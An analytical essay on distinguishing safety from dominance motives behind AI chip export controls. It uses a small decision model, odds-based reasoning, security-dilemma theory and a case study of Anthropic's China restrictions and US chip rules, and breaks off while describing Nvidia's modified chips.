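# Telling safety motives from dominance motives in AI restrictions

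## How safety and dominance can call for the same restriction

A government that limits other countries' access to artificial intelligence (AI) may fear what the technology can do, want to stay ahead of those countries, or both. If it fears misuse, the countries that lose access can hope to regain it by showing that they handle the technology safely, but this won't help if the government wants a lead. The two motives often lead to the same policy, so it is seldom possible to tell the motive from the policy alone.

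Either safety or dominance could lead a government to forbid its companies to sell their best AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to a rival power. If officials fear that the rival will use the chips to design weapons or break into computer networks, banning the sale is the obvious response. If they have no such fear and simply want their own armed forces and industry to stay ahead, they would still ban the sale, because the chips would help the rival catch up. In both cases, an outsider who reads the ban sees the same products, the same forbidden buyer and quite possibly the same preamble about national security.

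*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the safety case for export controls on AI chips. It proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium and keeping them from rogue actors, on the grounds that export controls on the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction have helped make catastrophes with those weapons rare. Governments tend to have broader aims. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes US chip controls as an attempt to constrain potential adversaries' military and commercial systems. Constraining commercial systems helps a state that wants a lead at least as much as one that fears an attack.

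A *restriction* is any rule that limits who may buy, use or build AI chips, models or related know-how, and the *restricting state* is the government that imposes it. Many restrictions are *export controls*, laws that require government permission before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how export control law reached AI in stages, covering first chips, then weights (the learned numbers inside a trained model), then models. The *safety motive* is the wish to prevent weapons use, cyberattacks, accidents and other harms from a technology, regardless of who leads in it. The *dominance motive* is the wish to keep or widen a military, economic or technological lead over others.

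The two motives differ mainly in whether it matters who leads in the technology. An official concerned only with safety would worry about a dangerous laboratory accident at home as much as one abroad, while an official concerned only with dominance would accept a good deal of danger as long as their own side stayed ahead. Real governments mostly have *mixed motives*, where both concerns influence the same decision, either because one official holds both or because different members of a coalition do.

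Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same observations, so we cannot use those observations to tell which is correct. The term is familiar from economics, where *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1975; published in a journal in 1976) applied it to two competing families of theory. Equivalence is always relative to a set of observations. The safety and dominance motives are equivalent, or nearly so, with respect to a ban on chips for a rival, but they may predict different actions by the same state elsewhere.

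### A model with three measures

A small model shows where they come apart. A state considers possible measures one at a time. Each measure has a safety gain *S*, a gain in advantage over other states *A*, and a cost *c* (lost sales, inspectors' salaries, annoyed allies), all on the same scale. The state puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on safety and the remaining weight on advantage. It adopts a measure if

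w·S + (1 − w)·A > c.

A state with w = 1 cares only about safety, and a state with w = 0 cares only about dominance. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a National Academies study of Cold War controls, recommends a rule of the same form, in which policy should compare the benefits of controls against adversaries with their costs among allies and trading partners. The model differs only in splitting the benefit into safety and dominance.

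| Measure | S | A | c | Left side of the rule | Adopted when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the rival's chips | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 − 2w | always |
| Bind one's own firms equally | 5 | −6 | 2 | 11w − 6 | w > 8/11 ≈ 0.73 |
| Cap chip sales to neutral states | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 − 3w | w < 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

Blocking the rival is worth 8 to a state that cares only about dominance and 6 to one that cares only about safety. Both figures exceed the cost of 4, so every state does it. Binding one's own firms to the same limits makes the world safer but gives away part of the lead, which is why *A* is negative. Only a state that puts a heavy weight on safety does this. Capping sales to neutral states keeps them behind but does little for safety, since those states were not going to hurt anyone.

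A state that weighs the two motives equally (w = 0.5) values blocking the rival at 7 against a cost of 4, binding home firms at −0.5 against a cost of 2, and capping neutral states at 2.5 against a cost of 2. It therefore blocks the rival, leaves its own firms alone and caps the neutral states. Every state with w below two thirds does the same, including one with w = 0. An observer who sees this pattern can conclude only that safety has less than about two thirds of the weight. The observer cannot conclude that the officials are lying when they talk about danger, because danger may be half of what motivates them.

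The numbers are illustrative and describe no real rule. The cutoffs also depend on the costs, which is a serious problem for inferring motives from behavior. If binding home firms costs 5 instead of 2, perhaps because the state has no qualified inspectors, even a state with w = 1 leaves its firms unrestricted. If capping neutral states costs only 0.5, every state does it, including the pure safety state, because the safety gain of 1 exceeds the cost. In both cases, a measure that used to separate the motives no longer does, even though the motives haven't changed.

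### From yes or no to odds

Outside observers do not know *S*, *A* or *c* for a real state, so they have to work with probabilities. A *discriminating feature* is a visible property of a restriction that is more probable under one motive than under the other. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one motive divided by its probability under the other. Observers update by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio.

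An observer might start with even odds, 1:1, that a state's main motive is safety rather than dominance. The state then bans chip sales to its rival. If such a ban is 90% likely under either motive, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds stay at 1:1, so the ban, however important, is no evidence about motive. Next, the state caps sales to harmless states as well. If this is 20% likely under the safety motive and 60% likely under the dominance motive, the likelihood ratio of 1:3 moves the odds to 1:3, a 25% chance that safety is the main motive.

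The absence of a cap on neutral buyers is also evidence, though weaker. Its probability is 80% if the motive is safety and 40% if it is dominance, so it moves the odds to 2:1 in favor of safety.

The method most easily goes wrong when further features are multiplied in as if they were independent. Each new feature should be weighed by its probability given the features already counted. Suppose the state also makes neutral buyers report where their chips are, and that this requirement, taken alone, is also 20% likely under safety and 60% likely under dominance. Multiplying again would move the odds from 1:3 to 1:9. But a state that caps sales needs reports to enforce the cap, whatever its motive. Given the cap, the reports are close to certain under either motive, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the odds should stay near 1:3. Features of one restriction usually come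 from one drafting process in one ministry, so they should rarely be independent.

The percentages are judgments, and a good innocent explanation changes them. Officials might cap neutral states because they fear *diversion*, the passing of a controlled item from its permitted buyer to a forbidden one. If that fear raises the probability of a cap under the safety motive from 20% to 45%, the odds move only from 1:1 to 3:4.

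### Scope, targets and response to threat

Three properties of a restriction are both visible from outside and likely to vary with the motive.

| Test | More likely under the safety motive | More likely under the dominance motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Scope**: which items, uses and actors the restriction covers | Dangerous items and uses; comparable limits on home firms | Anything that helps a competitor, dangerous or not; home firms exempt |
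| **Targets**: which countries, companies or people it excludes | Those who might misuse the technology or lose control of it | Those who might catch up, however careful they are |
| **Response to threat**: how it changes as the danger it cites changes | Tightens, loosens or ends with the danger | Follows the gap between states and ignores the danger |

The most telling detail about a restriction's scope is usually how the government treats its own firms. An observer has to look beyond the export rule to find this, because export controls by nature apply to foreigners. A government motivated by safety might well regulate domestic companies through a separate law, and its export rule would then look one-sided even though its policy as a whole was not.

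*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows what a list of targets drawn up for safety might look like. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would limit state-of-the-art chips for countries without effective regulation of frontier AI (the most capable systems). That criterion could limit access for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are large buyers of chips, though they could presumably lift the limit by regulating. By contrast, the paper attributes chip-producing states' participation in today's controls to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and the politics of US alliances. The motives still overlap in the proposal, which lists competitiveness alongside security among the reasons producers would refuse to supply an unregulated "compute haven".

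Several things that have little to do with either motive can produce the same features.

Ease of enforcement is probably the most common reason that safety and dominance lead to the same restriction. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends controls on chips partly because chips are physical objects that a government can locate and count. A ministry with either motive might therefore restrict chips and ignore equally dangerous software. It might also exclude a whole country because vetting each buyer there is too much work, and a blanket exclusion looks a lot like an attempt at dominance.

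*Lobbying* can weaken a restriction or strengthen it. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, notes that the United States has kept peacetime controls since the 1940s for national security, foreign policy and economic purposes, and that Congress has wanted coordination with allies partly so that US exporters do not lose out to foreign ones. When exporters win an exemption, the rule has a gap that neither a safety motive nor a dominance motive would predict. Firms that fear foreign competition may instead lobby for restrictions. Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, accepts that export controls can be the best available response to a genuine security problem, because they act at its source, but warns that governments could also misuse them to shift wealth from their neighbors to themselves. Svetlicinii and Su, in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article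 XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (2024), report similar worries about disguised protectionism in controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

*Bureaucratic delay* makes the third test mostly uninformative, because old rules can stay in force after they stop serving either motive. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique from the last years of the Cold War, objects that the United States still controlled powerful computers and numerically controlled machine tools after its producers had lost their monopoly on them. A strict reading of the table would count this against a safety motive, since the controls prevented little once foreign suppliers could provide the goods, and also against a dominance motive, since there was no monopoly left to protect.

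Governments can loosen a restriction for *revenue* or *bargaining* even if the danger hasn't changed. A treasury that earns money from each sale has a reason to allow sales. A government in a trade dispute may impose a restriction intending to trade it later for a concession. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, observes that states in such disputes have reason to pretend to want more than they do. The timing of a change can help identify the motive. A change made a week after engineers fix the flaw that the rule cited favors safety. If the rule changes on the day of a summit, bargaining is the better guess, and the change is little evidence of either safety or dominance.

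Each of these mimics weakens a test without reversing it. It makes a feature more likely under the motive that the feature would otherwise count against, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Many restrictions contain a number, such as the performance above which a chip needs a license, and how the state sets that number is a clue to its motive. It can set an *absolute threshold*, based on what an item can do regardless of who is ahead, or a *relative threshold*, based on the gap between itself and others.

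A restriction meant for safety and one meant for dominance can be identical at first. Suppose a country's best chip scores 2,000 on some measure of performance. One law bans the export of chips that score above 1,000, and another bans the export of chips that score more than half as much as the country's best. Both limits start at 1,000. Three years later the country's best chip scores 6,000, so the relative limit has risen to 3,000 while the absolute limit is still 1,000. A chip that scores 2,500 is now legal to export under the relative limit but not under the absolute one. If a chip that powerful could have helped someone design a weapon in the first year, it still can in the fourth. A state that now allows its export was probably protecting a lead, unless defenses against the weapon have improved.

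Officials can disguise a relative threshold as an absolute one by writing a fixed number into the law and revising it at every product launch, so the history of revisions is better evidence than the wording. A more fundamental complication is that some dangers are themselves relative. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recounts how Japan asked at the London naval conference of 1930 for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, while the United States held out for 60%. The Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference would make an American attack possible. The dispute was about a ratio, but at least as Japan put it, it was also about safety, because the danger to a fleet depends on how much stronger the opposing fleet is.

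Jervis's discussion of nuclear missiles on submarines provides the opposite case. These missiles are hard to find and do not threaten each other, so each side can use an absolute standard. It can decide how much destruction is enough to deter an attack and stop there, however many missiles the other side builds. The threshold test should therefore work best for harms that do not depend on who is ahead, such as those from a pathogen recipe. Cyberattack is a harder case, because a defender's safety may depend on having better AI than the attacker.

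### What follows when the target cannot tell

Jervis tells these stories as part of an argument about the security dilemma, the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether offensive postures look different from defensive ones. Of the four possible combinations, the worst, which he labels "doubly dangerous", is the one where attack has the advantage and the postures look alike. States that are content with what they have then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and they also behave like aggressors, because attacking is the best way to protect what they have. He thinks Europe before the First World War came close to this.

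The argument is that rivalry is worst when defensive and offensive measures look alike and offense has the advantage. People sometimes leave out the second condition. If the measures look alike but defense has the advantage, states still misread each other, but one side's extra strength adds more to its own security than it takes from the other's, and two contented states may find policies that suit both.

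When defensive and aggressive postures differ, observers can learn about a state's motives from its posture. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could defend themselves but not start a fight. Observers also look for acts that a contented state would have no reason to take. In January 1939 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain remarked that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what further armaments could be for. Jervis warns that such inferences often fail, mainly because states underestimate how threatening they look to others, and that a heavily armed state may be frightened rather than aggressive.

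A ban on chip exports cannot occupy territory, but it resembles the indistinguishable weapons Jervis wrote about because it weakens the rival whatever the motive behind it. The rival has to decide what the motive was, and a mistake could have serious consequences. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an extreme version, in which foreign governments come to believe that the United States will use a lead in AI to threaten their survival and are tempted to go to war first. The paper does not assume that such a decisive lead is technically possible, but the fear of one could be enough to create that temptation.

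### Can anyone know another state's intentions?

In International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a summary of his longer work, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions. Only a handful of people know a state's real plans, and they can keep quiet or lie. He thinks indirect evidence doesn't settle the question either. Even with the archives open, observers still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony. Knowing a state's goal would not settle what it plans to do, since a state that wants only security may seek it by eliminating its rivals. Institutions constrain powerful members only weakly, past conduct is a guide only while leaders and circumstances stay the same, and both peaceful and aggressive states have reasons to misrepresent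 themselves. Future intentions are even harder to judge because they may not exist yet.

Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) extends the argument to pairs of countries that supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, and finds acute uncertainty in each pair. The chapter *Against Optimism* bears directly on the three tests, because in it he rejects the claim that several weak clues can add up to a dependable indicator.

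*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) replies to Rosato. The most exact statement of the case against his view is Kydd's 2005 model, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out and tests. Two players, each either benign or hostile, meet twice, and each knows only its own type. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a partner who cooperates, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting. Either type loses 1 if exploited, and both players get 0 if neither cooperates. The stakes of the first meeting differ from those of the second and may, for example, be a fraction of them.

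Cooperating in the first round carries the same risk for benign and hostile players, but hostile players also give up a chance to exploit the other player. Benign players are therefore always somewhat more willing to cooperate, so there must be a range of first-round stakes at which they cooperate and hostile players refuse. This range narrows as the prior chance that the other player is benign falls, but it never disappears. With these payoffs, it runs from 50% to 100% of the second-round stakes when that chance is one in four, and from 20% to 25% when it is one in ten.

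Yoder and Haynes ran the game with human subjects. Cooperation worked best as a signal at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in theory. Benign pairs often ended up competing anyway, and low initial trust did more damage than the model predicts. People seem to learn from credible signals, but less than they should.

Yoder's later article adds reasons why reassuring another state is harder than showing resolve, though it denies that reassurance is impossible. A signal is credible to the extent that sending it would hurt a dishonest sender. Reassurance is harder when the signal would also hurt an honest sender, as binding one's own firms would. In the three-measure model, even a state with w = 0.7, whose concern is mostly safety, refuses to do it. Seeing a state bind its own firms is therefore much stronger evidence than seeing it decline. If 30% of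 safety-minded states would bind their firms and only 3% of dominance-minded ones would, seeing a state do it moves even odds to 10:1 in favor of safety, while seeing it decline moves them only to about 0.7:1. Yoder also points out that the receiver often cannot tell which issue lies behind an unfriendly act, and that a state with hostile goals has reason to attribute the act to an issue the receiver cares little about. A dominance-minded state would therefore gladly call its ban a safety measure, so the stated purpose of a restriction has a likelihood ratio near 1.

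How far Rosato's pessimism applies to AI restrictions depends on the question being asked. The states he describes must decide whether to trust a rival with their survival, and for that even a 10% chance of hostility may be too much. Someone asking why a government capped chip sales to a neutral country can settle for odds of 1:3, based on evidence that Rosato would rightly call inadequate for trust. His doubts about combining clues are more relevant, though here they amount to the problem of whether the clues are independent. Three independent features with likelihood ratios of 1:2 would usefully move even odds to 1:8, but if all three followed from one decision, they would move the odds only to 1:2.

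His point about the future mostly holds. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty for AI as two problems. The "type shift" problem is that a state's preferences can change, either because new officials take over or because the existing ones change their minds. The "power shift" problem is that a state's conduct under present constraints may be a poor guide to what it would do once AI had removed them. A government could restrict chips this year out of honest fear of misuse, then discover that the restriction had given it a commanding lead and keep the restriction for that reason.

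## Mixed motives and the charge that safety is a cover

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down and the US government to keep advanced chips out of China. Within two days, Chinese officials and state media replied that the talk of safety was a cover for dominance. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ..." (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

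Most people who argue about charges like this think that the safety talk is a cover, that the concern is sincere and a lead is a means to safety, that both motives are real, or that the motive doesn't matter as long as the measure does good.

### Safety as a cover

An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" that only appeared to be about global security. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report the editorial and a foreign ministry spokesman's complaint about "fearmongering".

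The best argument for this position comes from comparing what people say they fear with what they ask for. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, observed in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that Amodei says slowing AI will require China's cooperation, yet he wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Critics can also point to President Trump, who, according to Castillo and Chan, played down calls for his administration to slow AI development the day after the essay appeared and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that feared the technology regardless of who built it would presumably have shown more interest in slowing its own companies.

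Writers in developing countries have made similar complaints about other technologies. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, objected in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) to unequal nuclear rules under which five powers treated their own weapons as a source of security and everyone else's as a danger. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in Egypt, makes a milder complaint about AI, that the aggressive US approach to China is undoing progress toward a global framework for safety.

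These arguments are good evidence that some Americans want dominance, but much weaker evidence that nobody fears AI, which is what calling safety a "cover" implies. The Chinese government also has an obvious interest in making the charge, because it wants the chips. It worries about AI too. Castillo and Chan note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

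### A lead as a means to safety

Amodei thinks the United States needs a lead in order to be safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that AI has started to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. Slowing down would give companies time to catch up on safety. But Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that US companies have over authoritarian regimes, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. With a lead of twelve months, American companies could spend up to twelve months on safety work, so on this view anything that sets China back gives them more time for it.

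If Amodei is right, the model with three measures separates safety from advantage too sharply, since part of the gain in advantage is also a gain in safety. But the two motives still differ visibly in how a government uses its lead. A government that wants a lead for the sake of safety should be willing to use it up by making its own companies slow down. If it gains a year on its rival and continues at full speed, Amodei's argument no longer explains its behavior.

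The argument also depends on the leader being more careful than the follower. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Shultz adds that American companies aren't preventing the problem very well, since OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behavior by its models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will remain an obedient tool of governments. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, it helps little that a democracy built them first.

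Anthropic argued in May 2026, in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the paper's assumption that the next two years will settle the competition, and points out that Amodei published a version of the two scenarios in January 2025. If the decisive period keeps moving, a temporary lead is worth less, and arguing for a permanent lead starts to look like arguing for dominance.

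Still, people who do not sell AI models can also conclude that slowing China could make the world safer. One example is *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, so he would pause first and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed, moving as slowly as possible without losing and trying to slow China down to buy time. His priorities are in a different order from Amodei's, but his fallback includes much the same kind of measure.

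### Both motives at once

Some of Amodei's Chinese critics take a more moderate view than their government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei's remarks reflected several considerations, including commercial ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products but said people should take the long-term risks seriously. In the United States, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

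A government is likely to have mixed motives, because it is a coalition. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which starts from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close legal competitors for a day. The Baptists make the public case, so the bootleggers can stay quiet. A politician can please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons, and regulators are content because they can easily check whether a bar is closed. The law tends to last because repealing it would annoy both groups.

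The Baptists in this story are sincere, even though the bootleggers profit from the law. But the bootleggers may influence what the law contains. If the Baptists wrote it alone, they would presumably also want the police to pursue illegal sellers, and a law that the bootleggers quietly helped to pass may not provide for that.

A ban on chip exports can have the same kind of support. An official who fears biological weapons, a general who wants better drones than China's, and a company with Chinese competitors can all back it, and it makes little sense to ask whose motive is the government's real one.

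One person can also have both motives. An AI executive may worry about cyberattacks and also own many shares in their company. More worryingly, the shares may influence the fear. Liu argues that describing AI as decisive for national security turns a company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation, which gives executives a reason to believe the description as well as to repeat it. Their sincerity is therefore weak evidence that the danger is as large as they think. Outsiders can correct for this by asking people without a stake, such as academic biologists, how large the danger is.

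### Does the motive matter?

John Stuart Mill is the classic source for the view that a good measure is good whatever the motive. In *Utilitarianism* he says that someone who saves a drowning person does right whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. A footnote to the 1864 edition answers a critic who imagined a tyrant pulling his enemy out of the sea to torture him. Mill replies that the tyrant differs from the ordinary rescuer in his *intention*, meaning what he wills to do, because the rescue is only the first step of a much worse act. He defines a *motive* as the feeling that makes someone will the act, and says it affects whether the act is right only if it changes the act.

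If a state blocks a chip sale to prevent an attack, enjoying its lead as well does not make the act worse. But if it blocks the sale so that it can later threaten a weakened rival, its intention is different, and it should be judged on the whole plan.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer reaches a similar view of war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He looked for purely humanitarian interventions and found only mixed cases. When India invaded East Pakistan in 1971, it stopped the Pakistani army's massacres, but it also wanted to send millions of refugees home and weaken its main enemy. Walzer counts the invasion as humanitarian anyway, because India's motives led it to do what the victims themselves wanted, and its troops soon left. He judges the American intervention in Cuba in 1898 less favorably. The United States also had mixed motives, but its non-humanitarian motives changed what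 it did. After ending Spain's brutal rule, it occupied the island and imposed terms that the Cuban rebels had not fought for.

One good reply to the claim that motive is irrelevant is that motive predicts what the restricting state will do next, including whether it will relax the restriction once the danger passes. Mill more or less concedes this when he says that motive matters a great deal to our opinion of a person, especially when it reveals a disposition to act well or badly in future.

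The other reply is that motive affects whether excluded states comply. Suppose that meeting a safety demand would cost a state 3 and that regaining access to chips is worth 10, but it regains access only if safety was the real motive. If it puts the probability of that at *p*, it complies when 10*p* > 3, so it has to think the chance is above 30%. An observer who put the chance at 25%, as in the earlier example of a cap on neutral buyers, would refuse. (If complying also makes the state itself safer, the bar is lower.)

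In Castillo and Chan's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it computing power. Lifland wants a pause partly because it would show China that the United States is serious. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. A restriction that would otherwise do good may therefore do harm if the excluded state misreads its motive, so a sincere government has practical reasons to make that motive visible.

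### Two questions to ask instead

If motives are usually mixed, asking which one is real is less useful than asking whether the state would have adopted the measure without the safety concern, and which details of the measure only the dominance motive explains.

The first is the lawyer's "but for" question. It works when one motive was necessary and the other wasn't, but fails under *overdetermination*, where either motive alone would have been enough. In the earlier model, a state that weighs safety and advantage equally gets 3 from the safety gain of blocking its rival (half of 6) and 4 from the advantage (half of 8). Whether it needs both motives to act depends on the cost of blocking.

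| Cost of the ban | Adopted without the safety concern? | Adopted without the wish for advantage? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | No (4 < 5) | No (3 < 5) | Both motives were necessary |
| 3.5 | Yes (4 > 3.5) | No (3 < 3.5) | Only the wish for advantage was necessary |
| 2 | Yes (4 > 2) | Yes (3 > 2) | Either motive was enough |

The officials have the same mixture of motives in all three rows. When the ban costs 2, a critic can truthfully say that the state would have imposed it even without the safety motive, and conclude that safety was a pretext. But a defender can make the same argument about the wish for advantage. If both inferences were valid, neither motive would have had anything to do with the ban, which is absurd. Either motive alone is especially likely to be enough for a low-cost measure against a rival, so "they would have done it anyway" is a poor argument against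 such measures.

Asking about the details of a restriction avoids this problem, because two motives that both favor a ban will rarely favor exactly the same ban. In the model, for example, concern for safety alone could never justify the cap on sales to neutral states. If a state adds that cap to a ban on its rival, the cap still reveals the dominance motive, even when either motive alone would justify the ban.

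American air pollution law provides a real example of mixed motives. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how environmentalists and producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States supported the same rules for new power plants. A plant could have cut its emissions cheaply by burning low-sulfur coal from the West. But the rules required every new plant to remove a percentage of the sulfur, whatever coal it burned. Even plants burning western coal therefore needed expensive equipment, so that coal lost much of its appeal. Concern about clean air can explain why there was a limit, but the interests of eastern coal producers explain the percentage requirement much better.

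A detail that only a dominance motive explains shows that this motive was present, but it doesn't show that a safety motive was absent. The same measure may contain other details that only a safety motive explains. The method also requires an observer to imagine how someone with a single motive would have drafted the rule, and the observer may overlook an innocent reason for a detail, such as ease of enforcement.

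### Anthropic and its Chinese competitors

Anthropic is a company, not a state, but it wants restrictions on the country where some of its strongest competitors are based. It could therefore be both the Baptist, who supports a restriction on principle, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. It also imposed its own restriction a year before Amodei's essay.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred customers that are majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted regions, wherever the customers are located. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, presented the rule as part of a responsibility to put national security first and said that no other frontier AI company had gone as far. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, the company's announcement, gave more specific reasons. It said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or work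 with the intelligence services, and that their use of Anthropic's models could end up helping the military. It also said that these companies might use the models to improve their own AI and compete with American and allied firms, so competition was among the stated reasons from the start.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is some evidence of a concern beyond profit, but it isn't decisive, because a company might accept such a loss to stop competitors from learning from its models. The rule's wide scope is also weak evidence of motive. It excludes even Chinese-owned businesses that have nothing to do with AI or the military, which could reflect hostility to China or the difficulty of checking each customer.

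Amodei asks for much more in the 2026 essay. He wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and, as Stan reports, to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centers abroad. He also wants a crackdown on unauthorized *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, by companies in authoritarian countries. Bauschard quotes his two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would take risks with AI that American companies are trying to avoid. The second is that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason is a safety motive. The second is harder to classify because it is a fear of harm, but the harm depends on who leads.

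Anthropic's commercial interest is plain. Karpf notes that the company was preparing to go public, had just finished two profitable quarters and was beating OpenAI, its main American competitor. Chinese competition was also growing. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) describes how, that July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that ranked above most American ones and that anyone could download. Xiao argued that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect Anthropic's advantage.

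Amodei's replies do not answer the Chinese critics individually. In July he had said that his objection was to selling chips to China, not to open models. In the September essay he acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

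Amodei might well have asked for the chip curbs without the safety concern, since they would hold back Anthropic's competitors at other companies' expense. But he might well have asked for them without the commercial interest too, given that Lifland, who has no models to sell, would use similar measures as a fallback. Either motive seems enough to explain the request, so asking whether he would have made it without the safety concern cannot settle whether safety is a cover.

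The details are more informative:

- **Distillation.** Shultz calls this a commercial concern rather than a security threat, and a company that sells access to its models certainly has reason to stop others copying them. Safety could explain the request too, if the copies have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Commerce seems the better explanation, but not the only one.
- **Outside evaluators.** Anthropic committed itself to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, without waiting for its competitors. Safety explains this better than commerce does, although a good reputation is also worth money.
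- **A coordinated slowdown.** This would bind Anthropic, which sounds costly, but a slowdown that applies to everyone also helps to preserve the leader's position. Amodei himself says that it need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the US lead. Both motives explain it.
- **Export controls during cooperation.** In November Amodei described his plan as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Someone concerned only with safety might have offered chips in return for verified safeguards, as the proposed Secure Chips Agreement does. A wish to stay ahead would explain keeping the controls, but so would his doubts about whether anyone can verify Chinese compliance.

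A mixture of safety and competitive motives fits the evidence best. The evaluators are hard to explain if safety is merely a cover. But Amodei doesn't seem to care only about safety either, since the 2025 announcement listed competition among its reasons and the 2026 essay sets a wider American lead as a goal. The most useful further evidence would be Anthropic's reaction if China accepted inspections that Amodei considered adequate. If he then supported selling China chips, safety would look much more like the main reason for the curbs.

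## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. It tightened these controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. They are the closest real counterpart to the ban on a rival in the three-measure model. In the model, every state adopts that ban whatever its motives, so evidence of motive has to come from the details.

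### How the limits worked

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers controls on dual-use items, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule covering chips that reached two limits. The first was 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep sharing results. The second was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800.

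The rule applied to all of China, and most license applications faced a "presumption of denial", so the Bureau would refuse them unless it had a good reason not to. The rule also restricted computers containing the chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers, machines for making advanced chips, and work by Americans for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It covered many foreign products whose makers relied on American technology.

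Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had a widely used chip, the A100, that only just reached both limits. It scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to lower only one number. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similarly modified version of its newer H100.

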